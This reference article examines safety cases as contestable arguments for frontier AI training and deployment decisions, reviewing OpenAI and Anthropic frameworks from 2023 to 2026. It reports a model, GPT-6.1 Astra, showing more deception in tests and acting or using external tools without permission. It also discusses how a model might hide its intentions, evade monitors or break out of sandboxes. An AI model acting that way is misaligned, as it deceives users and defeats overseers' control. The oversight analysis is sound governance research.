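# Safety cases as written, contestable reasons for frontier AI deployment decisions

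## What a safety case is and what makes one contestable

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and petrochemical works. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and companies have shown growing interest in writing them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes. A safety case informs the decision whether to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. Supporters hope that if a developer has to write down why it thinks a model is safe enough, other people can find the weak steps in the argument and dispute them.

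Safety cases are much older than the AI debate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that they were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, connect their rise to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly assured safety by following specific design rules, and critics complained that such rules did not push companies to assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

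The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, quotes a British defence standard that requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case. Comprehensibility is easy to overlook, but it matters because readers cannot dispute an argument they don't understand.

### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they fill in each part for an imaginary model.

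The scope specifies the system and how it is deployed. The hypothetical model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free account can use it through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case.

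The objectives define "safe enough." In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a given level of capability.

The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence through claims and inference steps. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. An inference step is a move from evidence or lower claims to a higher claim, together with the reason meant to justify it. The sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The writer breaks that claim down into a set of capability "red lines" and claims that the model crosses none of them.

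The evidence includes test reports, a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines, a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities, and a report from outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its failures.

In outline, the reasoning climbs like this:

tests → the model crosses no red line → the model cannot cause serious harm → the yearly risk is below 10⁻⁷

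Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this sketch is sound, and its layout makes one reason for doubt fairly easy to see. Test results can support the claim that a model fails at certain tasks. But to conclude that the risk is below one in ten million, the developer must also show that the red lines cover practically every route to a thousand deaths, and a round of expert consultation can hardly establish that precisely enough to support such a low figure.

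The difference from neighbouring documents is clearest on a single question. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and the model completes 3 of 40 trial attacks (the figures are invented). The pile of test results contains the score. A system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, presents the score next to many others. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, and it might require extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 10 of the 40. In a safety case the developer has to go further and defend several claims about this one model:

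- that the testers got close to the best performance the model can give;
- that failure on these 40 tasks is good evidence of failure in real attacks;
- that a model below the company's threshold is safe enough to release in this way, to these users.

The third claim separates a safety case from a compliance check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes frameworks as protocols for keeping risk at an acceptable level. A developer could follow its protocol exactly and still have set the wrong threshold. Buhl and colleagues therefore require the case to justify the framework as well as show that the developer followed it.

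In practice, safety cases and system cards can overlap. Buhl and colleagues note that system cards arguably already make inability arguments, though without laying out their structure. They suggest that the first safety cases could simply make those arguments explicit.

### From writer to decision-maker

Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the board or a regulator. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision. In nuclear power and rail, for example, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence.

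The reviewer has to check whether the lower claims, if true, imply the objective, and whether the evidence supports those claims. An argument can pass one check and fail the other. For the second check, Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers rerun some of the developer's tests.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe the same path in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for AISI, but in their version either the red team or the decision-maker can reject the case and send it back to the writer with feedback. They say safety cases are probably most useful, for now, for decisions inside companies, and they leave sharing with third parties and publication "in some format" for the future. A case can therefore go through the whole process, including rejection and revision, without anyone outside the company reading it.

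It also matters when developers start writing the case. Feakins and colleagues criticize most work on AI safety cases for treating them as something to produce once the model exists and only the release decision remains. In the older assurance field, they point out, a case runs from the start of development to the system's retirement, and engineers call an aircraft safe because of choices they made throughout its design, with flight tests as one step among many. Buhl and colleagues do recommend starting the case when a developer plans a training run and updating it after release, though Feakins and colleagues find their treatment brief. A reviewer who first sees the argument a week before launch may find a flaw in how the developer filtered the training data, but by then the developer is unlikely to retrain the model. Feakins and colleagues use the assurance field's term "paper safety" for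 cases that merely approve what a company has already decided.

By contrast, a developer might announce only that it has assessed a model and found it safe to release. A critic can then dispute the conclusion but cannot identify where the reasoning went wrong, because the developer has not shared its reasoning. The developer can reply by repeating the conclusion.

Companies often give brief reasons for their deployment decisions. When OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. These sound like good reasons, but a reader cannot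 tell from them how much worse the scores were, what score would have passed, or whether the predecessor, already on the market, had met the same standard.

### The proponents' argument

The hope that written arguments will make developers easier to challenge rests on a chain of premises. Buhl and colleagues do not number them, but their paper contains or needs each one:

1. Writing an argument out exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden.
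2. People other than the writer can check an exposed assumption.
3. Checking finds errors.
4. The errors that people find change decisions.

If all four premises hold, requiring developers to write safety cases should lead to better decisions. Later sections test each premise against the evidence. This section gives the reasons for taking them seriously and the obvious places where they could fail.

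Buhl and colleagues illustrate the first premise with safety frameworks, many of which assume that a model below certain thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. Whoever writes a safety case has to state that assumption and defend it. Buhl and colleagues add that an explicit structure makes it easier to trace which parts of the argument are affected when evidence changes, for instance when a safeguard stops working.

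The premise assumes that the people who sign a safety case did the thinking in it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubt that this still holds. A good safety case used to be adequate evidence that its writers understood their system. Under time pressure, and with AI tools that can produce coherent-looking text, a company could now produce a safety case without understanding its system. The assumptions in the document might then have little to do with the ones the company acted on.

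AISI's plans for research on safety cases rely on the second premise. Experts disagree widely about basic matters, such as whether capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and AISI treats this as a reason to publish sketches of safety cases early so that others can criticize them. It also argues for detail, even where the writers have to guess, because readers can find flaws in a detailed sketch more easily than in a high-level argument. Such criticism takes skill, however, and Buhl and colleagues call a capable review body essential because weak review in other industries has let errors and confirmation bias through.

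The third premise has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Most practitioners consider them effective, while critics say they create a false sense of assurance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases are the right approach for a technology that changes this fast.

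The fourth depends on who can block a release. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers commit to holding back future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. Without such a commitment, or a regulator with a veto, a company can read about a flaw in its argument and release the model anyway.

Some of the benefit does not require the whole chain. A writer who cannot fill in a step may find the gap before any reviewer does, and fix it. Buhl and colleagues emphasize this advantage when they call safety cases a tool for thinking. It helps the developer manage its own risks, but it gives outsiders no new power to object.

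### Four conditions for a contestable decision

A decision is contestable when outsiders can find the reasons for it, check them, and dispute them with someone who must answer. The word has a history in political philosophy, where Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argued that democracy needs a "contestatory" side as well as an electoral one. He observed that few people would happily call a regime democratic if it held impeccable elections but had no means of challenging it, such as a viable opposition or an independent judiciary.

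For decisions about AI models, the definition splits into four conditions. The division is this reference's own.

1. **Location.** A critic can point to the claim or inference step that she disputes.
2. **Evidence.** She can see what the developer offers in support of that step.
3. **A place to object.** Some person or body accepts objections from people in her position.
4. **An answer.** Someone has a duty to respond, either by changing the decision or by defending it with reasons.

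In the earlier example, a model completed 3 of 40 trial attacks. A security researcher might suspect that this score understates what the model can do because the testers gave it poor tools. If the safety case includes the claim that testers got close to the model's best performance, she knows which claim to dispute. To support her objection, she needs details of the test set-up as well as the score. She also needs somewhere to send the objection, and a recipient who cannot simply ignore it.

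A written safety case meets the first condition with little else needed, and it meets the second if the supporting reports are included. The other two depend on institutions. Buhl and colleagues list an appeals process and regular audits of the review body among the checks that regulators will need to consider, but the format of a safety case creates neither. A decision may also meet all four conditions for an internal red team but none for the public, so calling it "contestable" without saying by whom would be misleading.

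The duty to answer does little good if the person who owes the answer does not understand the case. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers produce a "personal understanding statement", a small argument, similar to a safety case, that they understand enough to decide. They would have to show that they can explain the material, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The group worked out suitable tests for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but has not yet tried them on decision-makers, so their practical value is unknown.

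### Safety cases against rules

Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, but they count lower transparency as a disadvantage of basing regulation on safety cases rather than specific rules. Rules are typically public, clear-cut and of manageable length, whereas a safety case may be partly secret, long and technical, so outsiders may struggle to judge whether the regulator reviewed it properly. This problem is worse because, as they also note, compliance depends on the regulator's subjective judgement, so inadequate cases might sometimes pass.

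This is compatible with the claim that safety cases expose reasoning to scrutiny, because the two claims compare safety cases with different alternatives. Inside a company, the alternative is a loose collection of test results and memos, which is harder to examine than a structured argument. In regulation, the alternative may be a published requirement to run a particular test, and anyone who learns whether the developer ran it can check compliance without reading two hundred pages.

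A rule that requires a specific test gives critics no way to question whether the test was enough for a given model. A developer that has run the test has complied, and a critic who thinks the test is too weak has to take that up with the people who write the rules. With a safety case, critics can raise the question for every model, but only if they are allowed to read the case and have the expertise to follow it. A public-interest group with no access and few engineers could well find a crude rule easier to contest.

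Buhl and colleagues still favor safety cases, mainly because frontier AI changes quickly and nobody yet knows which specific rules would keep risk acceptable. They would let regulators add rules where the risks are better understood, and replace safety cases with rules for older capability levels as the frontier advances. To make up for the lost transparency, they suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. These measures all depend on a regulator, so they don't help when a developer reviews its own case without one.

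## How developers have recorded deployment decisions, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have mostly reviewed their own deployment decisions, so outsiders have depended on what the companies chose to publish or, more recently, what new laws required. In 2023 the companies mostly published test results. By 2026 some had begun to publish arguments for their decisions, or at least to describe the arguments they expected their staff to write.

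A reader can check each document for five things: a top-level claim (for instance, that the risk from releasing the model is acceptable), an argument for that claim, evidence, the name of whoever made the decision, and the objections of people inside the company who disagreed. Insiders have seen the data, so their objections could help an outsider quickly find the weak steps in the argument.

Many of the documents are rules for making decisions. A safety framework describes what a company intends to do with any model that reaches a certain level of capability, but does not explain why the company concluded that a particular model stayed below that level.

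### Ratings and thresholds at OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card. It had not yet announced thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous to release, so readers had no stated standard for judging the evidence in the card.

In late 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a standard for releasing models. A new team would rate unreleased models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" on several kinds of risk, and the company would release only those rated medium or low, The Edge Singapore reported. The board could overrule the chief executive on whether a release was safe.

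Outsiders can check a rule like this fairly easily. If OpenAI publishes a rating of "medium" and then releases the model, it has followed the rule, and a critic who sees the tests can dispute the rating. But if she thinks medium-rated models are dangerous too, she disagrees with the framework, where OpenAI set one threshold for all its models.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two capability levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also have such safeguards during development.

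Showing that safeguards meet the "sufficiently" standard takes an argument about who might attack the system, how often the safeguards would fail and how bad the result would be, because a test score can't establish that they are good enough. OpenAI already wrote Capabilities Reports, and it added Safeguards Reports, which describe the protections and assess how well they work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a plan to publish both with each new model.

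According to the same article, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports, citing a company spokesperson, that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and that its leadership rotated every year. The company's head of preparedness had left that job weeks earlier and made the change public himself on LinkedIn.

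OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk did not rise. Under this exception, the top-level claim changes from "this model is safe enough" to "this model does not raise the overall level of risk", and a critic needs quite different evidence to dispute it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

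Anthropic made arguments central to its safety framework when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions tied safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version calls for a "strong argument" that the company has dealt with each risk.

The policy recommends, as an industry-wide standard, that developers make a strong argument that their models will not commit sabotage that greatly and permanently raises the risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself and lists the kinds of evidence it expects to need, including assessments of what the model can do, monitoring or restriction of its use inside the company, and signs that it has no tendency to sabotage. A safety case could start from the claim that a model will not commit such sabotage, but its writer would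 still have to supply the inference steps, such as why good behaviour in tests is a reason to expect good behaviour when the model has real access to the company's code.

Anthropic sets out its arguments in Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. The first runs to 104 pages and covers four dangers:

- production of chemical and biological weapons of known kinds;
- production of novel chemical and biological weapons;
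- high-stakes sabotage by AI models;
- automation of AI research itself.

Besides threat models, evidence and safeguards, a report should contain reviews of the company's past decisions, which few other developer documents promise.

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the overall risk at the time of publication, but the company releases models on a faster schedule (every two months or so, by thezvi's estimate). It has therefore committed to assessing what has changed since the last report whenever it releases a new model. For a model that only its own staff use, it must do this within 30 days of realising that an assessment is needed. This is one of the few published deadlines for any record about internal deployment. Because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic recognises the need, staff could be using the model for some time before anyone writes down why that is acceptable.

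Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report. If "marginal" risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a new model could help a skilled team plan a biological attack, but a competitor already sells one that is just as helpful. It would be false to say that the new model poses little risk, but releasing it might still add little. To dispute a claim that the added risk is small, a critic needs to know how well the competitor's safeguards work, and the report making the claim may itself rest on only an outsider's knowledge of them. Requiring extra signatures for such claims makes sense, because a company that wants to release a model can usually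 find a less careful rival to compare itself with.

A Risk Report does not block anything, whatever its conclusion. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers this an advantage, since writers can be more honest and complete if a damaging paragraph will not stop a launch. He may be right about the incentives, but because the report blocks nothing, readers cannot tell which conclusions, if any, would have changed the company's decision. In a safety case, the argument is supposed to justify the decision, so a reviewer who refutes the argument also removes the grounds for going ahead. thezvi accepts that the reports influence release decisions, but he objects that Anthropic presumably judges the strength of its own argument.

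At least one internal disagreement at Anthropic became public. A reader quoted by thezvi was struck by how critical one of the company's own teams was in its review of a sabotage risk report, a separate document on the danger that Anthropic's models might work against the company. Outsiders who read such a review can start with doubts raised by people who know the systems well.

### A justification that can lapse

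OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It wrote the document to meet legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of its approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to requiring a safety case than the company's earlier rules did. Before OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must document why they are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold." The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts contribute recommendations "as available and appropriate."

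To illustrate the second requirement with an invented example, suppose OpenAI justifies a release on the ground that the model cannot find unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. It might say that this justification would lapse if users built a tool that let the model succeed after a few thousand attempts. If someone later demonstrated such a tool, OpenAI could not easily dismiss the result, because it had said in advance that this would undo its argument. Outsiders can hold the company to the condition only if they can read it.

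The framework is less helpful on what "acceptable" means. It defines systemic risk by the size of the harm, with examples such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but gives no probability. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a yearly probability, so a critic can at least say that the evidence falls short of it.

OpenAI also sorts capabilities into three tiers for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets no such tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk the framework covers. In cyber offence, a model reaches the highest tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. In loss of control, a second-tier model can reliably evade detection even when people monitor its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before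 it acts. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

OpenAI uses test scores to help assign these tiers, and it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model completes 3 of 40 trial attacks, the company should assume that determined users will get more out of it. This sensible precaution answers one of the most common objections to capability tests. But OpenAI also relies on what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to get from scores to a tier. That probably describes accurately how experts weigh mixed results, but it gives critics nothing specific to dispute unless the documented justification breaks the judgement into parts.

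The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It extends to internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

### The September 2026 guidelines for training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI shifted its attention from releasing models to training them. After a security incident in July and early signs that its Astra models might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI explained the pause in a public post and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding."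 With this phrase, OpenAI identified the kind of evidence it wanted but not how much would be enough.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines on how it wants to make such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. The company was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice.

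A detailed account of the guidelines appeared in Chinese, in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety documentation for the run.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the report.
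4. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
5. If a new problem threatens to invalidate the case, such as a newly found security hole, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected training.

The documentation has to cover three technical subjects. The first is alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developers intend. OpenAI wants staff and AI agents to search the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. The Indian Express reported that it also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block progress. These thresholds matter for the rest of the argument because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone.

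The second subject is containment. Developers should use checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from frontier training runs to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. They should also store transcripts of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The third subject is monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. In August OpenAI had relied on staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

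In an invented example of how the procedure might work, the training team claims that its sandbox will hold, citing as evidence that a checkpoint from the previous run failed to break out. A critic objects in the dissent report that the new run will end with a more capable model, so the old test proves less than the team thinks. The team offers to repeat the test halfway through the run, but the head of safety decides that this is too late and vetoes the run. The decision was contestable inside OpenAI because the critic could locate the step she disputed, see the evidence for it and take her objection to people who had to answer it.

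People outside the company would see this exchange only if OpenAI published it. In 卜's account, internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's duty to inform the public concerns serious cases of misalignment. Once an investigation ends, OpenAI should publish the findings, the post-mortem and the changes it will make, and tell affected third parties as soon as possible. A training run that goes badly could therefore leave a fuller public record than one that goes well. thezvi would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it.

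Three reviewers hold vetoes: the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported. This is a real change from the 2025 framework, in which a group advised and management decided, because one unconvinced reviewer can now stop a run. But all three are senior managers at a company that loses time and money whenever a run stops. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff.

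The head of safety's independence also matters. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the role. If that arrangement still applied in September, the person with the safety veto was also responsible for the progress of research.

OpenAI wants the leaders responsible for a run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it might also discourage them from classifying a borderline event as an incident. The guidelines' other checks, such as the unalterable transcripts, would have to catch any such misclassification.

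The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI excluded both internal and external deployment from them. The guidelines set out what OpenAI intended to do and had begun doing, so they show what a safety case for a training run should contain but do not include one.

### Dissent outside the documents

The value of a dissent report depends on its author's willingness to dissent. Days after the guidelines appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the company's safety cases programme.

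The three protested in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak as openly as before. OpenAI's research leaders rejected this in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, writing that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns, and said debates about safety happen at OpenAI every day and are often highly critical.

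An outsider cannot settle this dispute from two public statements. But if staff have become more cautious, whatever the reason for the dismissals, a mild dissent report under the September procedure is weaker evidence that the argument is sound. And if the daily debates are as critical as OpenAI's leaders describe, almost none of that criticism appears in public documents.

### Review from training to release

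OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 addressed the deployment decisions that the September guidelines had left out. The company divides a model's life into three stages: research, where it trains and tests the model in sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

The review assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The main protections differ by stage. During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it cuts frontier training off from the live internet. Employees then give the model access to the web, internal messages and the company's code, according to IT之家's report on the post. Sandboxing then offers less protection, so the case for safety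 has to rely more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

This is the outline of an argument that a critic can assess. OpenAI reasons that if one layer fails, others will prevent or limit the harm, which holds only if the layers do not fail together. A model that hides its intentions could weaken two layers at once by appearing well aligned in tests and evading the monitors. OpenAI emphasises that monitoring works better when a model spells out its plans in its reasoning. A full safety case would have to show how much protection remains when a model stops spelling them out.

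Some claims in the post are specific enough to test. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor with access could time it. The claim that the combined protections are sufficient is much broader, and the post describes only in general terms how OpenAI assesses it.

OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. A reader can't tell from this wording whether either body looked at any particular decision. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had also engaged four outside assessors two days earlier and described their work as "complementing our safety cases".

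At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and that the first threshold should concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Like a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. Whether outsiders would gain anything depends on whom developers would have to convince.

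### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released one Astra model and cancelled the release of the next. The public records of the two decisions differ a good deal.

OpenAI explained its concerns about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August it determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until the company had moved them to more secure environments. On 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, it identified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the release began two days later. The company also published a system card, which it later cited as one of its discussions of how well people can monitor its models.

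In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

An outsider can build a fairly precise objection from these pieces. The Preparedness Framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Monitoring is one of OpenAI's main safeguards, and OpenAI says it had become harder with this model. The outsider can therefore ask why the safeguards were sufficient in September. OpenAI may well have had a good answer, for example that other protections had improved by more than monitoring had declined. The outsider can ask the question because OpenAI published the standard, the capability level and the weakness, but had to collect them from several places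 and connect them, which the writer of a safety case is supposed to do.

The public first heard about GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that Saachi Jain briefly cited deception and a tendency to proceed without permission as the reasons. According to the article, which thezvi quotes at length, the model sometimes turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

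OpenAI's later accounts do not quite match. On television, chief executive Sam Altman treated the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users, according to thezvi's summary. In November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. These accounts can all be true, but a later reader would want to know whether OpenAI stopped the release because the model failed a safety standard or because it would have been a disappointing product. OpenAI should apply a safety standard to its next model too, but it has made no commitment to do the same with a judgement about product quality.

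A written argument is useful even when a developer decides not to release a model, for two reasons. First, a rejected model shows where the developer sets its standard for release, and outsiders could use that to check whether earlier or later models met it. Second, the developer may keep using the model after cancelling its release. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later members of the GPT-6 family from it, and the release decision does not cover what employees may do with GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime.

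### The documents compared

The table applies the five questions to the main documents. For a framework or a set of guidelines, the entries describe what the company has committed to produce.

| Document | Top-level claim | Argument | Evidence | Who decides | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | None measured against a set threshold | Left to the reader | Tests and safeguards | Not named | None recorded |
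| First Preparedness Framework, late 2023 | Models rated medium or low may go out | Built into the thresholds | Repeated evaluations | The company, with the board able to overrule the chief executive | General rules, so no record of a case |
| Revised Preparedness Framework, April 2025 (OpenAI) | Safeguards sufficiently minimise severe risk | Needed to show that safeguards suffice | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Management, on the advisory group's recommendation | General rules, so no record of a case |
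| Risk Reports, from February 2026 (as described by thezvi) | The overall level of risk from Anthropic's models | A "strong argument" for each main risk | Threat models, test evidence, safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and Trust | A critical internal review exists for a separate sabotage risk report |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 (OpenAI) | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | A documented justification, with conditions under which it lapses | Evaluations, red-teaming, expert advice | Advisory group makes recommendations | General rules, so no record of a case |
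| Training guidelines, September 2026 (OpenAI) | The run is safe enough to start or continue | Structured documentation, ideally a safety case | Alignment training, containment, monitoring | Senior leaders, each with a veto | A written report that the training team must answer |
| Interview on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 (quoted by thezvi) | The model regressed on alignment | Brief reasons | Test results, without figures | A named speaker, no named decision-maker | Researchers' concerns, at second hand |
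| Post on stage-by-stage review, November 2026 (OpenAI) | Protections suffice for each stage | A general outline | Descriptions of safeguards | Company, with possible review by the advisory group | None recorded |

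## Writing the argument so that each step can be disputed

Most of what AI developers published between 2023 and 2026 left readers to work out part of the argument. Research on safety cases has a similar weakness. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and found that writers often called a system no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. Many cited red-teaming or stress tests but left out how recent, independent or reproducible they were. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. Critics have to guess what the writer of such a case meant before they can dispute it.

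*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) numbers every claim in an argument that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Suppose a company wants to release a model called Kestrel and argues in the same way that Kestrel could not enable a severe cyberattack.

This is an inability argument, so it only suits fairly weak models. OpenAI could hardly have used one for GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. The developer of a stronger model would have to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model would behave well despite being able to do damage (a trustworthiness argument). The steps of writing the case are much the same.

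### Scope and top-level claim

The developer starts with the scope, because every later claim applies only within it. Kestrel's scope covers version 1.0, available through an API to registered customers for twelve months from release. Customers may connect the model to a web browser and to tools that run code, but they may not retrain it. Its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on the company's servers.

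These limits affect what the developer can argue later. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an openly released model offline, since people can copy it and pass it on. If Kestrel's case relies on an emergency shut-off, the case fails once the weights are public. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer may have to explain how it will prevent uses it has placed out of scope. If the case covers only "registered customers", Kestrel's developer must therefore give some explanation of how it stops a customer from reselling access to strangers.

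Next comes the top-level claim, which has to be something that could turn out false. "Kestrel is safe" doesn't qualify, since after almost any accident the company could say that it never meant perfectly safe. Kestrel's developer borrows the yearly limit from the sketch by Buhl and colleagues and applies it to cyberattacks:

*C1. In the twelve months after release, the chance that Kestrel's help causes a cyberattack that kills 1,000 or more people is below 1 in 10 million.*

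This is already a little generous to the company. The original limit covers every cause of death, so a full safety case would have to leave room under it for biological weapons and every other cause. The template addresses this problem with a separate claim that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to a precise figure would suggest more rigour than the field has. Their top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and they leave it to others to decide what is acceptable. In their post for AISI, Buhl and colleagues list the wording of the top-level claim as an unsolved research problem. The arithmetic for Kestrel shows how a numerical limit makes a case harder to support but gives critics something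 specific to dispute.

### Two notations

A writer can break C1 down in ordinary prose, but engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations.

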